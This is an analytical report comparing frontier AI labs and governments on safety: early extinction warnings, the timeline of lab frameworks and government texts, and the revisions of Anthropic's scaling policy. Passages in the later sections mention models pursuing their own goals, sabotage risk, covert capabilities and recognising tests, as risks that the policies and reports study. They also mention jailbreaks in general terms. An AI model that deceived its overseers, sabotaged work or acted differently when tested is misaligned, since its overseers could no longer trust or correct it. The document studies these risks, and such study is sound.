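# Whether Frontier AI Labs Have Been More Safety-Conscious Than Governments

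## What "safety-conscious" means and what would count as evidence

Frontier labs are companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Models lose the frontier label as more capable ones appear. Governments also use the term. In November 2023, according to Lawfare, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of such models.

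The heads of several frontier labs have said that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human control. Their companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous capabilities they will test for and say what they will do if they find them. Governments have moved at different speeds and in different directions, and since 2025 the United States and Britain have turned toward growth, security and military use. People arguing about AI policy therefore often claim that frontier labs have been more safety-conscious than governments. That claim became harder to judge in 2026, when several labs weakened their promises to pause and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had just released.

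"Safety" in this dispute nearly always means protection against catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group that studies the industry, objects to that restriction. She says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible future disasters and too little on harm from the chatbots people use now. If she is right, the comparison favors the labs from the start, because it judges everyone on the subject the labs chose and gives governments no credit for work such as policing fraud.

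### The argument for the claim

The argument has five premises:

1. The worst risks from AI are global and long-term, so most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after today's officeholders have left.
2. People at frontier labs understand these risks better than officials do, because they build and test the models.
3. The labs have acted on what they know. They wrote frameworks, ran tests and sometimes held a model back.
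4. Governments have strong incentives to neglect such risks, and further incentives to want powerful AI anyway.
5. What governments have done fits those incentives, above all in the United States since 2025.

Premises 1 and 4 are about incentives, and Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) makes the fullest case for them in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He argues that governments run up debt and subsidize fossil fuels because officials answer to domestic voters at the next election, and that governments also compete militarily. His main precedent is nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly while racing one another to build weapons, leaving the civilian power industry worse than stagnant. He expects governments to regulate chatbots tightly too, while letting militaries use AI freely.

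A commenter on the essay raised two good objections. The first is that a member of President Biden's cabinet wanted Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on AI alignment, in a top post at the US government's AI safety body, which is hard to explain if governments always ignore long-term risk. This shows only that incentives don't fully determine what governments do. The second objection seriously weakens the essay's conclusion. A government can regulate companies without arming its military, or the reverse, and rules that slow commercial research would probably slow military AI as well, since the military draws on the same science.

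Tabarrok offers no support for premises 2 and 3. He concedes that private incentives are "far from perfect" and never says that the labs are careful. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is one source that makes a direct comparison. It credits Anthropic with a belief in guardrails that goes beyond "media soundbites" and contrasts the company with a Trump administration committed to full-scale acceleration. This comparison covers only one company and one administration, so it is much narrower than the general claim.

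### Whom people would rather trust

Even if labs have been more careful than governments, it does not follow that they should be in charge, though many people make that inference. The labs themselves mostly reject it. Anthropic writes that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe". *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is uneasy about private control of AI and prefers joint governance to control by government alone. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told X users he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. These statements are easy to make, but they do run against the speakers' apparent interest.

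People who think governments would be safer custodians of AI usually start from competition. The forum post *Should we nationalize AI development?* argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive work) is winner-takes-all, so each company puts capability ahead of safety for fear of losing. Merging the companies into one agency would reduce that fear and free effort for safety. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reaches a similar conclusion because he distrusts the companies' owners. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for state action doesn't permit harm below it, but he has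 a point that a company is proposing when the state should be able to intervene.

The weak step in the merger argument is its assumption that all the rivals are domestic. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single Western project might push China to speed up, and would remove competitors who now have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research. Forethought calls the balance very unclear and guesses that centralizing is net bad, mainly because it concentrates power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes government control and describes what would make it safe. The first priorities it lists are to keep checking whether the project can control systems smarter than people, and to keep open the option of turning back. A government that did both would already be safety-conscious, and whether governments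 are safety-conscious is the question in dispute.

People can oppose government control of AI without believing that the labs are cautious. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues from competition, innovation and free speech, and he would presumably make the same argument if no lab had ever published a safety framework.

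Others trust neither. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, expect the Pentagon to maximize its fighting power and companies to posture for customers, and they consider both normal behavior. They propose new laws on military AI and procurement. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral sells the open models it recommends as the solution, and it had just received a failing grade for safety.

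### Four senses, two cases

An actor can be safety-conscious in the sense that it knows of a risk, promises to act on it, keeps that promise, or gives up money, speed or power to reduce it. In practice, an actor can easily do some of these without the others.

Anthropic, which warns of extinction and still releases its models, does better on some measures of safety-consciousness than on others. It scores as high as anyone on knowledge of the risks. Amodei has repeatedly raised the possibility that advanced AI poses existential risks, and Ackerman reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. It does worse on keeping its promises. Outside reviewers described by Axios say it is one of four labs that weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Its record on sacrifice is mixed. According to the University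 of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, judged a broad release irresponsible, and gave access only to selected partners. By June it had put another powerful model, Fable 5, on general sale.

A company that warns about AI's dangers while releasing new models is not necessarily hypocritical. The usual defense is that if a careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes this as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot sustain better practices alone. The defense may well be correct, but it would excuse almost any release, so outsiders can infer very little from a company's warnings about what it will do next.

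A government can block a release without ever mentioning extinction. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so its reasons are known second-hand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter cited national security and that the worry seemed to be a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

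Neither side reported extinction as a reason. The government had made no pause commitment, yet it took a model off the market over doubtful safeguards, which is close to what the labs' commitments had described. It gave up little by doing so, since most of the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, though Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. The company looks more safety-conscious if the evidence is warnings, but the government does if it is models withdrawn that month.

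### Cheap statements and costly actions

A careless company can publish a worried essay as easily as a careful one, so the essay does little to tell them apart. An action separates them only if the careless company would refuse to pay for it. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, builds its work on AI and "costly signals" around this idea. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down, and sorts them into four types:

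- **Tying hands** means promising in public, so that breaking the promise hurts. A pause commitment belongs here.
- **Sunk costs** come at the start, as with money spent on testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time, as with continuing verification of a system.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can earn them back later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

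Tying hands is the kind the labs have relied on most visibly, and it is fragile. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise and lose C through fines, lost trust or lost customers. The promise is safe only while C is larger than G. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. The paper is about states reassuring rivals, but both also apply to companies. In a "power shift", G grows, so a penalty that looked heavy when the company made the promise looks trivial beside what powerful AI could bring. In a "type shift", new people take over or the same people come to want different things. Either shift can lead a company to break a sincere promise, so a broken promise does not prove that the company was lying when it made it.

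What a lab loses by a safety decision also has to be weighed against what it gains. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost government business. Sanders and Schneier call the stance "primarily posturing" and suggest that the reputation Anthropic gained was quite possibly worth the lost contracts. They may be right, but nobody outside the company can check the sums. Even warnings of extinction might be profitable. Ackerman reports a common suspicion that apocalyptic forecasts advertise the power of the product ahead of stock market listings. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", denied that such predictions were a marketing stunt. His denial carries more weight than most because he had given up his job.

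The same test applies to governments. A government gives up much more by restricting its own army, or an industry it is counting on for growth, than by issuing an order against a company it is already fighting.

### Why the comparison is hard

Labs create the hazard that they warn about. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) asks what happens when the industry's conscience is also one of its most aggressive innovators. Comparing amounts of safety work can therefore mislead, because a company that builds a dangerous model and spends heavily on safeguards has far more safety work to show than one that never built it. Governments mostly respond to events, so some of their lateness reflects their role rather than indifference. But they are not bystanders. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.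 Governments can also bind every company at once, which the labs cannot do. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that the companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government leaves the pace to the market.

The other difficulty is that neither "labs" nor "governments" is a single actor. Amodei wants more regulation, while Altman, according to SiliconANGLE, thinks that approach sacrifices liberty for safety. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI take other positions. Governments differ even more. The European Union agreed in December 2023 on a law with a special category for models that pose "systemic risk". Britain's AI testing body, UK AISI, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and is home to some of the labs' strongest competitors. Several US states have passed AI safety laws, but Congress has passed no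 comparable statute. Tabarrok writes that at a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and took it to be about jobs.

Even one government's position can change quickly. The White House belittled safety concerns in 2025, and less than a year later was in what Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* calls "a mild panic". The Commerce Department lifted its June order within three weeks. So the answer depends heavily on which lab is compared with which government, and when. The claim looks obvious if Anthropic is compared with the Pentagon, but absurd if xAI is compared with the European Union. Sometimes labs and governments act together. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment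 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards.

Different kinds of evidence can prove different things. Dated statements show who knew of a risk and when, but not what they did next. The text of a commitment shows what a company promised, and later versions show what it withdrew. Outside graders can compare companies on one scale, though their choice of questions reflects their own concerns, and the index that Axios describes covers no governments. Official policy documents show a government's priorities, which a new administration can reverse in a day. Laws are stronger evidence, provided that someone enforces them, because they bind people who would prefer otherwise. Military contracts are evidence about both parties, since the buyer wants fewer limits and the seller wants the money. Decisions to hold back a model are the closest to a direct measure, because somebody loses revenue or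 access on a known date and only the reason remains in dispute.

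## Who warned first and who published first

Founders of the labs warned that AI might wipe out humanity years before governments made policy about it, but governments proposed rules for AI more than two years before any lab published a safety framework. People who disagree about who came first are usually talking about different events.

### Early warnings, 1965 to 2018

Neither labs nor governments were the first to suggest that AI could far surpass people. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far outstrip us. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller arguing that such machines might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). By August 2015 several nonprofits and academic institutes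 were working on the problem, and the charity evaluator GiveWell surveyed them and their budgets in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

Shane Legg was early among lab founders to warn about AI. He gave an interview in 2011, a year after he and his colleagues formed DeepMind, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his top risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could properly analyze the safety of something that nobody yet understood, and this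 gave labs a reason to keep building despite his warning.

Sam Altman wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence in 2015, before OpenAI existed. A later linkpost, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, reprints both. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that it could wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some unrelated goal, because most goals could make use of the resources people live on.

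In the second post, Altman asked the US government, and all other governments, to regulate AI. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do, and he suggested extra safeguards past a certain level of capability, such as computers cut off from any network and outside review of the code. Both ideas returned in 2023, the first as government testing of models and the second in the labs' safety frameworks. Altman also recommended Bostrom's book in the post and thanked Amodei, later of Anthropic, for reading drafts. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference in June 2015 that if he were President Obama, he would commit maybe $100 billion to AI safety research.

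The Obama administration considered the danger of superintelligent AI in its report on the future of AI, which came out on 12 October 2016, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI, a nonprofit devoted to AI risk, reproduced the relevant passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The passage describes a future in which superintelligent machines leave humans "extinct at worst" and mentions that influential industry leaders had recently voiced this fear. Officials concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the sensible near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

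Altman helped to start OpenAI in December 2015. In April 2018 it published its Charter, a short set of principles for developing AGI. OpenAI promised that if another project that took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter does not mention extinction, and it left OpenAI to judge when the condition applied, but no government had a comparable published commitment in 2018.

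### The first government texts

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's concerns were mostly different from Legg's and Altman's. The draft sorted uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, by how badly they could harm people's safety or rights, and it did not yet include a category for frontier models.

The UK Government came closer to the founders' subject in its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower", published on 22 September 2021. In a short passage, it wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals differ from the ones people intended. Two of the ten actions at the end of the governance chapter follow from this. Officials were to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI risks across departments, and to work with defence, national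 security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic ones. Neither action required anything of companies. In the same chapter, the government promised a "pro-innovation" position on regulation.

The strategy is long and gives misaligned AGI only a few sentences, but those sentences are a government's published position, and they appeared three days short of two years before the first lab safety framework.

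### Five months in 2023

The warnings and publications cluster in 2023, and labs and governments were talking to each other throughout. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

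Six days later the same three executives, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, signed the sentence that made the warning famous. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit the signatories to any action. The sentence came from a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, whose *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as executives from Microsoft and Google and a former president of Estonia. No leader from Meta signed. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) counts more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

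Politicians were quoting it within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023). She proposed a global expert panel on AI, modeled on the one that assesses climate science.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the idea of such frameworks earlier that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024.

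Also in September, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. The answers went online on 27 October, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to policies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government had asked about nine areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, and monitoring misuse. It published its own suggestions the same day. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that developers would decide in advance at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause. The government acknowledged that several companies were already doing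 something like this, so the method came from the companies, but the government got more of them to write down what they did.

Sunak had spoken the day before, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the extinction sentence and said leaders had a responsibility to act when the biggest developers themselves gave such warnings. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and promised an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models.

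On 1 November, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, the governments at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) traces the most serious risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It assigns "a particularly strong responsibility" to developers and does not use the word "extinction". A reader of the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording perhaps a B+, noting that the governments stopped short of naming an AI takeover or the death of everyone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a program on AI at Cambridge, was more positive in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), where he saw international consensus on potentially catastrophic harm. The softer wording was probably necessary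 for both the United States and China to sign.

The testing bodies also date from that week. On 2 November, Donelan (2023) wrote to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the government's existing taskforce, which had started with £100 million, was becoming the permanent AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. The United States also announced an institute during the summit.

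### How the answer depends on the count

The extinction statement came 155 days before the Bletchley Declaration, and Anthropic's framework came 43 days before it. These two gaps favor the labs most clearly, but other reasonable ways of counting give very different results.

| What is counted | Companies | Governments | Earlier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader treats extinction from AI as a real risk | Legg, 2011 | Sunak, jointly with three lab heads, 24 May 2023 | Companies, by about 12 years |
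| A published policy on AGI | OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | UK strategy, 22 September 2021 | Companies, by about three and a half years |
| A collective warning of catastrophe | Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Companies, by 155 days |
| A detailed text on frontier models | Anthropic's framework, 19 September 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Companies, by 43 days |
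| Detailed rules on any AI risk | Anthropic's framework, 19 September 2023 | EU AI Act proposal, 21 April 2021 | Governments, by about two years and five months |
| Binding law on AI | None | China's rules on recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Governments |

The 155 days between the extinction statement and the Declaration are a poor comparison, because a lab head could sign the statement in a minute on his own authority, while 28 countries had to agree on the Declaration's wording. Counting only until a serving leader repeated the warning in public shortens the gap to 106 days for von der Leyen and 149 for Sunak. Sunak had already put his name to a statement mentioning "existential threats" six days before the extinction statement came out.

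Only Anthropic had the 43-day lead over the Bletchley Declaration. OpenAI published its framework about seven weeks after Bletchley and Google DeepMind more than six months after, so it is inaccurate to say that the labs as a group published first. The length of Anthropic's lead also depends on which British document its policy is compared with. The government's suggested practices of 27 October, which covered many of the same topics as a framework and were more detailed than the Declaration, came 38 days after Anthropic's policy.

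Companies cannot pass binding laws, so it is fairer to compare governments' rules with companies' promises. By that measure, the EU was early on AI in general but late on frontier models. Its AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

### Does earlier mean more concerned?

Good and Bostrom warned before the labs and governments did, so if being early measured concern, comparing the two would hardly matter. The labs also borrowed from outsiders at nearly every step. Altman pointed his readers to Bostrom, a nonprofit supplied the sentence the three executives signed, and METR supplied the idea behind Anthropic's framework. The labs deserve credit for listening. The White House also listened, in 2016, but set the problem aside.

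A common explanation for the labs' lead is that they see their own systems first. Sunak made this point when he said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organizations developing it. The explanation fits 2023 quite well, because a company training a new model knows what the model can do months before any official does, and so is better placed to write down which capabilities would be alarming.

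Inside information does not explain the warnings of 2011 and 2015. No dangerous system existed then for anyone to have private knowledge of, and Altman thought superhuman machines were probably still decades away. He was reasoning from Stanford coursework, conversations with researchers and a published book that officials could also have read. The founders were therefore ahead of governments on the early warnings, and governments cannot excuse their lateness by a lack of inside information. A better excuse is that voters in 2015 had more pressing problems, which is roughly what people mean when they say that governments neglect long-term risks.

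The British request weakens the policies of 27 October as evidence of the companies' concern, because six of the seven companies published them after a minister asked. Anthropic's case is unclear. The government dated its request only to September, so the letter may have gone out before or after the company published its framework. In a later statement in the UK Parliament, a minister described all seven as responding to Britain's list of good practices. The publications are still some evidence of concern, since the companies faced no penalty for refusing and the government said plainly that its list was not policy anyone had to follow. But the companies apparently did not comply very fully. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and seven colleagues compared the policies with the government's 42 practices and found that the leading companies fell short.

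An early warning was a poor guide to later restraint, for both founders and prime ministers. Legg kept building toward human-level AI. Altman asked governments to regulate and co-founded a lab within the year, leaving himself little time to conclude that regulation was not coming. Sunak accepted the warnings but declined "to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Legg had said almost the same thing about safety research twelve years earlier. Sunak did spend public money on testing.

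### Warnings as advertising

People who suspect that extinction warnings are really advertisements can point to the timing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had chatbots on the market by May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, so it was convenient for them. If the skeptics are right, an early warning reflects marketing skill and is no evidence that a lab was worried.

The usual reply is to look at what the same people said before they had anything to sell. A commenter on the reprint of *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* argues that the posts are an honest record of his views, because he wrote them before he had a financial or reputational stake in AGI. This is a good argument, but it overstates how disinterested he was. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and Galef reports that he had recently put money into a company doing "AI safety research".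 People remember him saying at that conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He seems to have believed in both the danger and the business opportunity, and to have seen no great tension between them.

Signatories with nothing to sell are better evidence. Professors of computer science and experts on pandemics and nuclear technology gained no customers by signing, and many of them had no stake in any lab. Their signatures show that the warning was respectable even without the companies' backing, although they cannot show why any particular executive signed. Meta's absence also weakens the marketing theory. Meta was building large models too, so it would have had good reason to sign if calling AI an extinction risk were free publicity. Perhaps its leaders disagreed with the statement, or thought that endorsing it would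 harm them, for instance by inviting regulation.

But regulation need not hurt the company that asks for it. In 2015 Altman wrote that ideally the rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and within the year he was running a project that he presumably counted among the good guys. He may well have meant the remark as a point about safety, since he thought a great deal depended on who built the first superhuman system.

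## What company safety frameworks promised and how the promises changed

A safety framework commits a company further than a warning does, because the company states in advance when it must do something expensive. In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Most other labs had promised less, and some had already included exceptions in case a rival behaved badly.

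### How a framework works

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For biological weapons it worked like this:

1. Anthropic named a dangerous capability in advance, in this case enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon.
2. It tested its models for signs of that capability.
3. A model that reached the threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, against both misuse and theft of the model's weights.
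4. If Anthropic could not get those safeguards working in time, it would pause development and release until it could.

The tests had to come early enough to leave time for building the safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that Anthropic originally tested every three months, or sooner if "effective compute" (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also wanted the tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the danger level. If a model passed at effective compute C, the danger should lie beyond 6C, so the next test, due by 4C, should come before the model reached it.

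Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. It wasn't sure the models had passed the threshold, but acted as if they had. The main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that screen what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build these, which is believable because a launch depended on them. The safeguards were ready, so the policy's pause was never triggered.

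Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left most of ASL-4 and beyond for later, when it expected to know more. Its promise to pause therefore covered the most dangerous future models, but the company had not defined what would count as safe enough to resume.

### Loosening before 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published the lapses it found, which are listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and in one area had not designed its tests around the sixfold buffer. These lapses were small, and publishing them suggests that Anthropic cared about its policy. But most of the remedies loosened the policy. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, replaced the fixed buffer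 with a looser requirement, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, as well as better tracking of compliance.

The most important change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024 was in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares it with the earlier wording. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 text required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in a competitive industry. In its summary of the 2024 version, Anthropic still described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.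 Few people noticed that the commitment had lost much of its force sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to write the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee working for a foreign state, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by an insider adds little to it. That reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, but it was awkward to narrow the standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it.

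### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable | No general promise; Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
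| Future safeguards | Tiers for two levels ahead | The next level only, mostly as a duty to argue that the model is safe |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one set at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold: two years of progress in one |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force |
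| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, channels for staff to report violations, a yearly outside check on procedure, and a ban on employment contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns. It removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from the text, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals.

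The change to the research threshold is harder to defend than the others. Under the old text, if a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, so it still did some of the work. But the sequence fits a complaint that Williams and Freund report as one of the reasons for the rewrite, that companies have an incentive not to notice they have crossed a threshold when crossing it has serious consequences for them.

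The Risk Reports are the most useful addition. They must cover every publicly released model, and also internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each one Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must disclose when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are no safer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to a single threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It divides its case into eight claims, from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to one about deliberately engineered misalignment, and then lists ways the case might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than anyone realizes. Outsiders can dispute reasoning set out in this detail, which they could not do with a bare promise.

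Anthropic must arrange outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. If the company argues that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

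In Version 3.0, Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

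These promises do not require Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the situation it says it expects. They also require no delay when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, who are secretive, because each delay depends on clear or strong evidence of what they are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, but now it starts from lighter ones and tightens them if others do.

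### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the competitor scenarios. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate because a company is always free to pause. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and veto the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

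Anthropic kept changing its threshold for AI research. Version 3.1 defined it partly as AI doubling the rate of progress. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.1 compared progress with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4, in July, added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution.

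The difference matters if human-driven progress slows down. If the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI help, but AI brings it back up to ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. That could have counted as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but it doesn't under version 3.4. Anthropic says it wants to catch runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. That is reasonable, but the same threshold decides when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so raising it postpones both.

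Two months later Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

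Anthropic has done fairly well against its roadmap. By April it had launched its planned research projects on information security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months before the target date, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system had to match everything that participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty could find. Anthropic chose these goals and graded its own progress, and it says they are not hard commitments.

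### What the other companies wrote

Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks by the time Williams and Freund wrote. The frameworks vary a good deal in what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

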